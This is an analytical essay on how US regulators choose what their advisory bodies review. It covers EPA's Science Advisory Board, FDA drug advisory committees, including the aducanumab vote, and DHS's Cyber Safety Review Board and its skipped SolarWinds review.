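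Wheeler signed the final memorandum on 25 February 2020, two days before the SAB sent him its waters commentary. Under it, EPA staff would brief the chair on significant new proposals at a closed monthly meeting. The chair would then have ten business days to decide, with help from up to eight members who had relevant expertise. Peter Wilcoxen, a member who had called the draft "very badly flawed", said these changes substantially addressed his concerns, but other members still had reservations.

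On paper the chair gained the most, but in practice EPA probably gained more. It could now make its case in private to at most nine people, and the other 35 members lost their vote on what to review. The chair, Michael Honeycutt, had opposed the private meetings in the draft. His term was due to end that September, and EPA had become less willing to give members the customary second term. This doesn't mean he would have been lenient with the agency. Colleagues praised his defence of the SAB's independence, and he signed the waters commentary, but the process shouldn't depend on having an independent-minded chair.

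The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program raised two legal objections. The first was that the statute requires EPA to give proposals to the whole SAB, so consulting only the chair and a few members appeared to break the law. This is debatable, because EPA could send every member the papers and still let the chair choose which proposals to review, and the statute doesn't say how the SAB must choose. The second, stronger objection was that the memorandum provided for meetings about proposals EPA had already signed or published, while the statute gives the SAB access as soon as another agency receives a proposal for formal review.

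### The agency's case and the members' case

EPA said the new process would give the SAB early notice of major rules and consistent information about them. Timing was a real problem, because advice that arrives after a rule is final can't improve it. Delay was also a problem for the agency, which had hoped to finish the mercury rule by the end of 2019 and faced months of extra work if it accepted the SAB's call for a new risk assessment. Some of Pruitt's appointees had wanted to wait until rules were further along, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Debriefing the EPA's Science Advisory Board Meeting*. Waiting can make sense because proposals change. For example, EPA complained that the draft transparency report ignored a supplement to the rule that was still under White House review.

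But EPA had caused much of the delay. It took ten months to answer the SAB's letter about the transparency rule, and the June 2019 meeting was the first in a year, although the SAB's charter called for six to eight annually, as the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA Science Advisers Say Wheeler Is Limiting Their Role* notes. If slow reviews were the problem, the Administrator could have used his existing power to set a deadline for comments, without changing who chose the rules to review. Under the memorandum, EPA was supposed to engage with the SAB early, but the meetings were scheduled for after a proposal was signed or public.

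The SAB's limited time is a better reason to choose rules carefully than to let the chair choose them. A draft bill proposed extending the SAB's remit to every EPA risk or hazard assessment, which would have overwhelmed the board's limited resources, according to a document published by the House Science Committee Democrats. The old work group already saved the other members time by screening the rules first. Replacing it with a chair and eight helpers saves little more than the time the full SAB would spend on discussion. John Guckenheimer, a mathematician on the SAB, thought the discussion was worth having because members "all have different expertise and sensitivity to scientific issues".

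EPA also had some grounds for saying the SAB was straying from science into policy. It described the waters rule as a legal and policy decision "informed by, though not dictated by, science". In a draft of its commentary, the SAB dismissed "shifting legal opinions" and suggested that Congress needed to update the Clean Water Act, according to Mondaq's *The Science Advisory Board Agrees With Me*, though hydrologists have no special authority on either point. The SAB dropped both remarks from the final version but still claimed that it was "obligated by statute" to communicate the best available science, although the provision on proposed rules says only that it "may" comment.

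The full SAB's public debate seems to have helped here. Members also toned down the transparency report, and Lee (2020), in *EPA Advisers Try to Soften Tone of 'Secret Science' Report*, saw some of those edits as attempts to keep the SAB's standing as an impartial body. The draft review of the car standards expressly offered no view on the best regulatory decision. Even where the law settles what a rule must contain, the public can learn from a scientific review how the rule will affect the water.

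The members worried mainly that EPA would use its influence over selection to keep its weakest science from them. In written comments, Frey (2019) said EPA had been evasive when members asked about the technical basis for reopening the car standards. The narrow question about the transparency rule fits the same pattern. Eddie Bernice Johnson, who chaired the House science committee, went further and said the draft memorandum looked like retaliation for the SAB's critical reports, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Chairwoman Johnson Questions EPA's Proposed Guidance on Science Advisory Board Engagement* (2020).

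The evidence for retaliation is mixed. Wheeler called the process broken in June 2019, four months before the date on the draft reports but a year after the SAB voted to examine Pruitt's rules. He also made concessions on the final memorandum. The evidence of weak science is stronger, since all four drafts found serious problems. If those findings were right, the SAB was very good at picking flawed rules. However, the people who picked the rules also judged them, and nobody checked a sample of the rules they chose not to review, so the four reviews can't show that EPA's other rules were any sounder.

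### The 2022 revision and the dismissals

The Biden administration replaced Wheeler's process on 28 February 2022 with a new memorandum, which EPA (2022) said superseded all earlier procedures. One of its three signatories was Frey, who in 2019 had urged EPA to notify the SAB well before proposing a rule. Another was Thomas Brennan, head of the SAB's staff office, who had defended Wheeler's commitment to the SAB two years earlier.

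According to EHS Daily Advisor, EPA tells the SAB about planned rules it expects to send for interagency review. When it sends a proposal to the White House budget office for that review, it also sends the SAB the proposal and the supporting science. A work group screens the proposals, partly in closed preparatory meetings, and takes its recommendations to the full SAB.

| | Before 2020 | February 2020 memorandum | February 2022 memorandum |
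|---|---|---|---|
| Who screens | Work group | Chair, with up to eight members | Work group led by the chair |
| Who decides | Full SAB, by public vote | Chair | Full SAB |
| When screening starts | When EPA lists a planned rule | After EPA signs or publishes a proposal | Before or during interagency review |

*EPA tosses Trump-era review process for science advisers* (Brugger and Reilly, 2022) reports that Cullen, who had become chair by then, thought the new process complied with the law and still let members raise rules the work group had passed over. A work group had also been meeting under Wheeler's process, so practice had changed less than the two memoranda suggest. That group was recommending a review of parts of the Biden administration's proposed Clean Water Act rule, which is some evidence that the SAB did not scrutinize only Republican administrations' rules.

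The 2022 memorandum did not protect SAB members from dismissal. The Biden administration had replaced the board's membership in 2021, and in January 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed the members it inherited. EPA called this a "reset" to reverse the politicisation of its advisory committees. It named 37 new members on 17 April 2026, after about 15 months without an SAB to screen rules. The statute requires at least nine members but gives no deadline for appointing them.

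Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (2026) counted 21 academics but only five industry representatives among the new SAB's 37 members. Two members work for the chemical manufacturer Chemours, and Guillén (2026), in *Zeldin rebuilds Science Advisory Board*, also noted a prominent critic of mainstream climate science. The previous Trump appointees criticised four of their own administration's rules, so the new members may not approve everything EPA sends them.

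Repeatedly replacing the SAB's members could still make its advice less useful to EPA. Courts have given weight to EPA's scientific advisers when deciding whether a rule is sound, particularly to its separate committee on air quality. In Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026), a lawyer who follows these cases suggested that judges might defer less to advisers whom each new administration replaces.

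## Drug advisory committees: the regulator chooses the cases and writes the questions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines go to its drug advisory committees, writes the questions that members vote on, and picks about half of the voters specifically for each meeting. The committees have never had a claim to choose their own work comparable to that of advisers at the Environmental Protection Agency, who argued with administrators over who should pick the rules for review.

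### How a drug reaches a committee

The FDA keeps standing committees for different fields of medicine, such as cancer or pain relief. Most members are outside medical and scientific experts, but some represent patients, the community or industry. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Utilization of an advisory committee on the initiative of FDA*, any matter involving a prescription drug under review may go to one of these committees "in the discretion of the Commissioner", who heads the agency. The Commissioner also sets the committee's agenda. In practice, the review division, the staff examining the application, usually decides whether to refer a matter, according to Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees*.

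The regulator's staff therefore decide whether the committee checks their work. If they have misjudged an application but are confident in their judgment, they have no reason to refer it.

Anyone else may ask for a referral. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Utilization of an advisory committee at the request of an interested person* (2011) requires the request to show why the matter is important and why the committee should hear it now, and lets the Commissioner refuse it.

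The FDA tried to describe how it chooses which cases to send to a committee in a 2008 draft, *Guidance on Convening Advisory Committee Meetings*. The draft treated controversy as a reason to call a meeting, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Offers Criteria For Convening Advisory Committees In Draft Guidance* (2008). BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, objected in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Public and FDA Staff* that the agency should convene committees to answer scientific questions, not because of public debate or "sensationalism". Controversy is a poor guide to where the errors are, but a public meeting is most useful when people already distrust the decision.

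FDA staff also write the questions. Some are only for discussion, and others are put to a vote. Members vote simultaneously so that nobody can copy another member's vote. When the vote is favourable, the FDA often cites it publicly to support a decision, as it did with the COVID-19 vaccine for children.

The wording of the FDA's questions varies a lot, even when the decision to be made is the same. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) reports that the FDA asked some committees whether a drug's benefits outweighed its risks and others whether approval should "be delayed" until a trial finished. Members voted to delay two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, and the FDA approved both before the results arrived. An agency can overrule a vote to wait more easily than a vote that the drug doesn't work.

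The agency also influences who votes. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, examined 88 drug meetings and found that half of the voting members were temporary, brought in for their expertise on the topic. A cancer committee, for example, needs a specialist in the particular cancer. There is little sign that temporary members simply vote the agency's way. The FDA's later action matched the majority vote of temporary members in 87.5% of meetings and that of permanent members in 80.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

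### Refer or explain

Congress put one condition on the FDA's discretion over which drugs to refer to a committee. Before approving a drug with a new active moiety (the part of the molecule that produces the effect) or a biological product with a new active ingredient, the FDA must either refer it to a committee or give "a summary of the reasons" for not doing so in its action letter, which tells the company the decision. Congress added this rule in 2007 as section 505(s) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, according to the US Code (2020), and revised the wording in *Public Law 117–9* (2021).

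This rule reverses the duty to respond, since the regulator must explain why it did not seek advice. It imposes little burden because it delays nobody, and it creates a written record of every new drug that the regulator did not send to a committee.

However, the FDA gives this explanation only when it approves the drug, too late for a doctor who thinks the drug needed a public hearing to ask for one. The section also leaves out new uses for old drugs and safety problems that appear after a drug goes on sale. If the FDA rejects a new drug without a meeting, the section gives the company no right to learn why no meeting was held.

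The reasons the FDA gives don't tell a reader much. *Unwanted Advice?* (2022), a study of the agency's referrals by C. Joseph Ross Daval, Ameet Sarpatwari and Aaron Kesselheim, described them as a "broad rationale", according to Craven (2022), in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*. The FDA could satisfy the statute with a sentence saying that the application raised no difficult issues, but a reader couldn't tell from it which issues the staff considered, or whether they sent a similar drug to a committee the year before. The three researchers wanted the FDA to publish specific criteria for referral so that outsiders could compare each decision with a standard written beforehand, which would help more than longer letters.

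### How often drugs go to committee, and how often the FDA follows the vote

*Unwanted Advice?* covered the 482 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2021. Of these, 114 (24%) had gone to a committee first. Public Citizen, a consumer group, pointed out that the share was 55% in 2010 and 59% in 2011, but 8% in 2020 and 6% in 2021. The refer-or-explain rule was in force throughout, so having to give reasons did not stop the FDA from sending far fewer drugs to committees.

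Kesselheim had a stake in the subject, because he had resigned from an FDA committee in 2021 after the agency approved a drug against the committee's advice. But the counts come from public records that anyone can check. A bigger limitation is that the study includes only approved drugs, so it misses those the FDA rejected after a committee examined them.

Daval and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by counting meetings. They read the minutes of all 409 meetings on human drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found that the annual number fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in both 2020 and 2021. Meetings with a vote on a new drug fell from 26 in 2012 to 8 in 2021. The pandemic may have contributed, but they doubted that it explained much, since the FDA held meetings by video. Later applications may have been easier to judge, but none of these studies measured difficulty, so they don't show whether the FDA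 skipped meetings on the straightforward drugs or the difficult ones.

Three studies have compared committee votes with what the FDA did next. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covered the widest range of products, and the other two covered only drugs.

| Study | Years of meetings | Sample | FDA action matched the vote |
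|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2008–2015 | 376 voting meetings on medical products | 78% |
| Daval and colleagues | 2010–2021 | 298 votes on prescription drugs | 88% |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | 2017–2021 | 88 meetings on drug approvals and safety | 85% |

The studies seem to disagree about whether the FDA is more often stricter or more lenient than its advisers when it goes against their vote. In the earliest period it was usually stricter. RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* counts 62 decisions in which the agency rejected something a committee had supported. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA more often approved a drug its advisers had opposed.

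Much of the difference comes from how long after the vote the researchers checked the FDA's decisions. After a year, the FDA had approved 85% of the new drugs that committees supported and had not approved 88% of those they opposed. By November 2022, it had approved 97% of the supported drugs, but also 20 of the 60 drugs whose negative votes no later committee had replaced. For those 20, the negative vote was closer to a delay than a refusal. The median wait for approval was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one.

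A long wait often means that the company produced new evidence, so the FDA isn't necessarily dismissing the committee's advice when it approves a drug after a negative vote. But the FDA rarely asked the committee what it thought of the new evidence. Only eight drugs in the study had a second vote. Six of those lost the first vote and won the second, which suggests that members change their minds when the data improve.

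The 88% agreement between committee votes and FDA decisions does not prove that the committees influence the agency. Daval and colleagues suggested that members may instead be good at predicting what the FDA will do anyway, or that the FDA may arrange meetings to favour the decision it wants. The figure also excludes decisions the FDA made without a committee vote. In 2021, for example, the agency authorised a third dose of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for the general population without going back to its vaccine committee, which had declined to endorse the idea a few months earlier.

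### What the FDA asked about aducanumab

The FDA did send one of its hardest recent decisions, on the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab (Aduhelm), to a committee. The drug is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in 2019 when an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. With more data, one trial, Study 302, appeared to show that a high dose slowed patients' decline, but the other, Study 301, still showed no benefit.

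On 6 November 2020 the FDA put four voting questions to its committee on nervous system drugs, which had 11 voters that day.

| Question, in brief | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, without regard to Study 301, give strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does a smaller, earlier trial support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying disease process? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
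| Taking everything together, can Study 302 serve as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee* says that 10 of the 11 members voted against approval. That fairly reflects the mood, but the FDA never asked them to vote on approval. In its first question, the FDA also told members to set aside the failed trial, which was the main reason to doubt the successful one. If the FDA meant this wording to help the drug, it did not win the committee's support.

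In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab on a different legal ground, accelerated approval. This route lets the agency approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, as long as the company then runs a trial to confirm the benefit. The surrogate here was the reduction in amyloid. The decision depended on whether clearing amyloid was likely to help patients, but the committee had not voted on that question. It had voted on whether the drug affected the biology of the disease, and no member had voted no.

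The FDA could therefore say that it had not contradicted its advisers on the point that mattered. That argument has some merit, because the two routes have different tests and an agency should be free to change its mind after a meeting. The FDA also answered the committee's objections at length in its published review, which it seldom does, and *Unwanted Advice?* recommended that response as a model for other cases.

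But seven months passed between the meeting and the approval, enough time to ask one more question. The agency also knew how to ask it, having put both full and accelerated approval to the same committee in 2016 for eteplirsen, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Members voted 7 to 3 against full approval, with three abstentions, and 8 to 5 against accelerated approval, according to BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees*.

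The FDA approved eteplirsen anyway, so a second vote might not have stopped aducanumab either. But it would have shown the public what the experts thought of the amyloid argument before the agency relied on it. Several members resigned after the approval, including Kesselheim, who told The New York Times that it "might be the worst approval decision" by the FDA that he could remember. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 before the confirmatory trial finished, so the trial never showed whether it helped patients.

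The FDA chose this case well, since it picked a doubtful application and heard a frank opinion. But its framing of the questions worked badly, because the committee's opinion addressed a ground the agency later stopped using.

### The plan to stop reviewing individual drugs

In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, who headed the FDA's drug centre, told industry and advocacy groups that the agency "would like to get away" from committees that vote on individual drugs. He said these committees were redundant and took "a tremendous amount of work for the company and for the FDA". KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reported that he wanted committees to study broader questions, such as which outcomes a Duchenne muscular dystrophy trial should measure.

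Asking committees broader questions is a good idea because a committee that settles how to measure progress in a disease can improve later trials. A vote on one drug usually comes after the trial is over, when it is too late to fix. The FDA once held many more meetings on broader questions. Daval and colleagues counted 14 meetings without a regulatory vote in 2011 and one in 2021. The agency could have brought these meetings back while still holding meetings on individual drugs.

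Tidmarsh argued that meetings had become redundant because the FDA had started to publish its complete response letters, in which it tells a company why it won't approve a drug. It released 89 of them that month (MedPath, *FDA Moves to Eliminate Expert Advisory Panels for Individual Drug Reviews*). The letters do supply information that researchers lacked. For *FDA Advisory Committee Review of Supplemental Indications and Reasons for Non-Approval, 2008-2022*, Zhang, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) had to reconstruct the doubts about rejected new uses from committee discussions.

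Public Citizen replied in its newsletter, *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, that the rejection letters contain the agency's own thinking, whereas a committee provides outside experts' thinking before the decision. A drug that the FDA approves at the first attempt has no rejection letter, and an unwise approval is what many patients would most want an outsider to catch. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, called Tidmarsh's reasoning "hard to follow", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA moves to cut expert panel input on new drugs*.

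Tidmarsh also claimed that the committees weren't needed. He is probably right for most drugs, and few critics want a public hearing on every application. But the committees seriously reviewed the drugs that the FDA did refer, and often disagreed with the applicants. In the 219 meetings with a vote on a new drug from 2010 to 2021, they opposed approval 66 times (30%).

Tidmarsh partly retreated on the day the report appeared, saying the agency would decide whether to convene a committee "on a case-by-case basis", as BioSpace's *FDA Flip-Flops on Scrapping Adcomms* reported. By the time he resigned in early November, the meetings had largely stopped. The number of meetings fell by 65% from 2024 to 2025, and no committee met on a drug between July 2025 and the end of April 2026, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA to end 9-month advisory committee drought*. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm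 Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reported that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies found the agency had gone against more of the committee votes it received that year.

Fierce Biotech also quotes a senior FDA official who made a fuller case against the committees in March 2026. He said they were costly and slow, that companies curated the members of the public who spoke, and that some panellists hadn't read the papers and had financial conflicts of interest. These are serious complaints, and the one about speakers draws on published research. But the FDA appoints the members, grants waivers for their conflicts and runs the hearings, so it could fix much of what the official disliked, though any outside review would cause some delay.

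### Invited panels

The FDA kept consulting outsiders while the committees were idle. In 2025 Marty Makary, then the Commissioner, held public discussions with experts he invited, on subjects including hormone treatment for menopause and antidepressants in pregnancy. These panels did not vote, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act's charter rules don't apply when guests advise only as individuals.

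An invited panel is quick to arrange and can discuss a subject even if no company has submitted an application on it. It also gives the FDA even more control than a committee does, because the agency picks every speaker as well as the subject. Diana Zuckerman, who leads the National Center for Health Research, told KFF Health News that the only transparent thing was that "they didn't want to hear from anyone who disagreed with them". In November 2025 the FDA announced, without holding a committee meeting, that it would remove the most prominent warnings from hormone treatments for menopause. The evidence may support that decision, but we can't tell whether it does from a panel chosen by the decision's supporters.

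Makary had held the opposite view in early 2022, when he called it "a slap in the face to science" that the FDA had approved COVID-19 boosters for children aged 12 to 15 without consulting its vaccine committee.

### The committees return in 2026

At the first drug meeting after the gap, on 30 April 2026, the cancer committee voted 6 to 3 against camizestrant, an AstraZeneca breast cancer drug, and 7 to 1 in favour of a new use for the company's drug Truqap. In the camizestrant trial, patients switched treatment as soon as a test found a particular mutation, before scans showed the cancer growing. The FDA asked whether switching early had given them a clinically meaningful benefit. McKenzie reports in *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* that members repeatedly raised the lack of a proven gain in survival, which the trial was too small to detect. Harpreet Singh, a former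 FDA cancer regulator who attended, thought the meeting was necessary but would have preferred a "more conceptual discussion" of the switching strategy. Her suggestion resembles Tidmarsh's broader questions, except that she wanted to discuss them while reviewing a real application.

More meetings followed as Makary left the FDA, along with Vinay Prasad, who had run its centre for vaccines and gene therapies. Their temporary successors had said publicly that they wanted more committees, according to BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms—but to what end?*. The agency scheduled meetings for late July on two treatments it had rejected, Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and Replimune's for melanoma. The committee responsible had only four standing members at the time, and the FDA had until two days before the meetings to name the rest. A committee filled that late has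 little shared experience, and outsiders have almost no time to object to a badly chosen member.

A meeting that month on peptides, short protein-like molecules, showed that reviving committees doesn't guarantee rigorous advice. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reported that the panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or worked. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had wanted that result. Before the meeting, FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. The close vote suggests that the panel didn't approve the change automatically, but the case supports some of the senior official's complaints about committees.

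On 30 September the FDA (2026) announced a nationwide effort to recruit committee members, which should help fill the empty seats if the agency then uses the people it finds. Neither the long decline nor the revival required a change in the law. Public Citizen's *Worst Pills, Best Pills* has called on Congress to limit the agency's discretion sharply and make it convene committees far more often. Until Congress does, the number of meetings will depend heavily on who runs the FDA. That had changed again by 1 December, when *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported that the agency had another temporary head.

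## The Cyber Safety Review Board: incidents chosen by the government

From 2022 until January 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decided which computer intrusions and software flaws the Cyber Safety Review Board would investigate, much as the FDA decides which drugs go to its committees. The part-time Board could not study every serious incident, and DHS passed over the first one President Biden had ordered the Board to review.

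### What the 2021 order created

President Biden provided for the Board in a May 2021 executive order on cybersecurity. A White House (2021) summary said the Board "may convene" after a significant incident, but section 5 of the order is stricter. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to convene the Board when the President says so, and after any incident that leads federal agencies to form a Unified Coordination Group, a joint team that manages the government's response. The Secretary may also convene it at any other time. The members could not open a review themselves. Even the automatic trigger depended on the government, because federal officials decide when to form a coordination group.

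The Secretary held most of the other powers too, including choosing which companies had seats, naming the chair and deputy chair, passing the Board's advice to the President and deciding every two years whether the Board should continue. The order did not require anyone to publish the Board's reports or respond to them, although DHS did publish them.

When it started work in February 2022, the Board had 15 unpaid members, eight from government agencies and seven from the private sector, according to ProPublica. Its chair, Rob Silvers, was a DHS under-secretary, and its deputy chair, Heather Adkins, was a security executive at Google. It had no full-time staff, no budget of its own and no power to issue subpoenas, since a president can't grant subpoena power or allocate money by executive order. For its first review, it borrowed staff from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency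 (CISA), part of DHS, and relied on people agreeing to be interviewed (Cyber Safety Review Board, 2023). It also operated outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act and its rules on open meetings and papers.

### Why the Board never reviewed SolarWinds

The order required one review. The Board was to begin with the attack that had led agencies to form a coordination group in December 2020, and to make recommendations within 90 days. In that attack, Russian intelligence infiltrated SolarWinds, an American software company with thousands of corporate and government customers. The hackers also exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product and stole intelligence from the Treasury and the National Nuclear Security Administration, among others.

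Alejandro Mayorkas, the Secretary of Homeland Security, and Jen Easterly, the head of CISA, told the Board to start with Log4j instead. Log4j is free software that runs on millions of computers, and researchers had just found a flaw in it that could let attackers in. The Board reported in July 2022 that it knew of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure through the flaw, and made 19 recommendations.

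DHS gave several reasons for the switch. Silvers said that Log4j was more pressing, that the White House had agreed, and that government and industry had already "closely studied" SolarWinds. The department also called the 90-day deadline unachievable.

Log4j was a sensible choice, and even the technology industry's lobbyists later described it as an obvious one. Its urgency explains why the Board reviewed it before SolarWinds, but not why the Board took up a gang of hackers next, when it was free to return to SolarWinds after the Log4j review ended in July 2022. If the deadline for a SolarWinds review was impossible, that was a reason to ask for a longer one. Existing studies of SolarWinds also left a large gap. A 2022 study by GAO, the congressional auditor, looked at the effect on federal agencies and did not engage with Microsoft.

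GAO at first found that the Board had not carried out the President's instruction, and its draft report recommended that DHS order the review. DHS objected that this would duplicate earlier work. GAO then judged the instruction "fully implemented", accepting two other documents in place of a SolarWinds report. One was the Log4j report, which mentions SolarWinds once outside its footnotes. The other was a National Security Council review that is not public. GAO had not seen that review, but it had interviewed people who worked on it.

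DHS could skip the SolarWinds review that the President's instruction seemed to make mandatory without delaying any decision of its own. The NRC, by contrast, can't license a new power plant without its committee's review.

### Whether a review would have helped

Senator Ron Wyden suspected that DHS had avoided a review of SolarWinds because it would have had to document "serious negligence by the U.S. government". The government's cyberdefence system had failed to detect the attack. Federal officials held a majority of the Board's seats, and a DHS official chaired it. Wyden had no direct evidence of this motive, but the people with the most to lose from a review were close to those who decided against it.

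ProPublica's reporting focused on Microsoft. A whistleblower said the company had long known about the flaw the Russians used and had refused to deal with it. Microsoft did not dispute his account. None of the SolarWinds reports had identified or interviewed him, so the public learned of his account from journalists.

Wyden also thought that real oversight might have prevented the next big intrusion, the Chinese hack of Microsoft's email service in May 2023. The dates make this possible, because if the Board had reviewed SolarWinds from February to July 2022, its report would have come out about ten months before the hack. But the Board would have had to find out about the ignored flaw without any power to compel testimony, and Microsoft would have had to change its habits quickly. DHS replied that the two attacks were quite different and that a SolarWinds review would not necessarily have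 exposed the later weaknesses.

Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024) reported that Microsoft has also suggested a possible link between the Chinese group's compromise of an engineer's account in late 2021 and the 2023 intrusion, though the Board noted that the company had no evidence for this. If the link is real, the hackers had a foothold before the Board held its first meeting. A SolarWinds review would probably have embarrassed Microsoft into some improvements, but it is much less certain that those improvements would have stopped this attack.

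### The Lapsus$ report

The Board's second subject was Lapsus$, a group of cybercriminals who extorted well-known companies and government agencies. At a January 2024 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), three outside witnesses were lukewarm about the Board's choices or the resulting advice. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents 80 large technology companies, said that his members questioned the choice of Lapsus$ and that the report repeated existing advice. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said the Board added less when it duplicated other bodies' work on particular groups of attackers. He wanted the Board to work out why complex systems fail.

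Tarah Wheeler, who runs a cybersecurity company, summed up the first two reports as advice to install software updates and use better multifactor authentication, which her industry already knew. She wanted the Board to trace each point at which an organisation's processes had failed. Repeating familiar advice can still be useful if it gets a regulator to act, as the Lapsus$ report did. The Federal Communications Commission cited it when warning mobile phone companies about SIM swapping, in which a criminal takes over somebody's phone number.

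### What the Microsoft review found

In August 2023 the Board began to examine the intrusion into Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The hackers had read the email of senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, and the State Department had been the first to notice, as Fortune (2024) reported. The Cyber Safety Review Board published its findings in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

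*US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier, 2024) quotes the Board's main conclusions that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. The Board's report listed seven areas in which the company had failed to follow proper security practices or to detect or fix problems. It also criticised Microsoft for a lack of sincerity about what it knew of the breach. *CSRB Report on Microsoft* (Shostack + Friends Blog) calls the report a "well-earned rebuke" and says the Board gave the company the benefit of the doubt.

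Microsoft promised to carry out all the recommendations and announced a series of changes. Its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that security was now the company's top priority. The Board had no power to enforce any of this, but it had won a public commitment in about eight months, using volunteers and borrowed staff.

The review is the best evidence that a committee can investigate rigorously even when the government picks its subject. It is weaker evidence that a committee can do so on subjects the government would rather avoid. Federal agencies were the victims and a supplier was at fault, so DHS had little reason to want a lenient report. SolarWinds would have been a harder test, because both the government and a supplier had failed.

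Microsoft also cooperated fully, though it did not have to. Smith complained to Congress that the Board included executives from Microsoft's competitors, and warned that other companies might be less helpful in future. But Adkins and two other private-sector members had recused themselves. Three federal members had too, and colleagues from their agencies took their places. Recusal dealt with the most obvious conflicts, but it also removed people who might have understood the technology best. Herr told the Senate that a board whose members had no possible conflicts would know too little about the systems it investigated. He suggested a core of full-time members, with substitutes of similar expertise for anyone who had to step aside.

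### The dismissals of January 2025

The Board's fourth subject was Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign linked to China that had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, DHS removed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Board. In a memorandum, the acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, referred to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. DHS invited the dismissed members to reapply.

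Brookings, a think tank, argued that the decision derailed the Salt Typhoon investigation. DHS dismissed every committee at once, so the dismissals don't show that anyone wanted to stop that particular review. But the effect was the same, and DHS didn't have to justify stopping the inquiry into how the hackers got in. Bellovin, who had worked with two other DHS committees, predicted in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that the replacements would tell the department what it wanted to hear.

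DHS does not appear to have revived the Board since. Members of Congress who wanted such a body in 2026 proposed new ones.

### The duty to investigate air accidents

Supporters of a cyber board usually take the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as their model. It is an independent federal agency with full-time investigators and its own funding from Congress. The law requires it to investigate civil aviation accidents and report publicly on the causes. It has more discretion in other modes of transport. For example, it can choose which road crashes to investigate.

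Wheeler said that if the NTSB worked like the cyber board, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing's chief pilot and Delta's chief revenue officer would investigate air crashes in their spare time.

In aviation, the duty to investigate prevents most disputes over whether investigators avoided a subject. If an airliner crashes because the FAA approved a bad part, no official can skip the investigation on the grounds that earlier studies covered the problem. The duty also protects the investigators, because a manufacturer can't claim it was singled out when the NTSB would have investigated the crash whoever built the aircraft. Under a similar rule, nobody would have decided whether to review SolarWinds, so Wyden would have had no such decision to be suspicious of. He could still have complained that the review was shallow, since a duty to investigate doesn't determine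 how thorough the investigation is.

Such a rule would be difficult to write for cyberspace. Unlike plane crashes, intrusions can be hidden or go unnoticed for months, and there are too many to investigate them all. Congress would have to define a class of serious incidents, and somebody would have to decide which incidents qualified. Biden's order tried to define such a class with its coordination-group trigger but left that decision to the government. An independent body could apply the definition instead, perhaps using the number of people or agencies affected.

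A duty to investigate doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the findings either. Senator Richard Blumenthal said at the 2024 hearing that many of the NTSB's excellent recommendations are not implemented. Herr said the law requires the FAA to consider them but lets it decide how to carry them out. He thought Congress could put two or three key agencies under a similar duty to respond to the cyber board, although much of the board's advice would be for private companies.

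### Proposals to let a cyber board choose

DHS wanted a stronger board. In 2023 it published draft legislation to make the Board permanent, with its own funding, full-time staff and limited subpoena power, but by mid-2024 nobody in Congress had sponsored the bill. Silvers defended the use of volunteers, saying a new agency would be very expensive, take years to build and compete with the rest of government for scarce experts.

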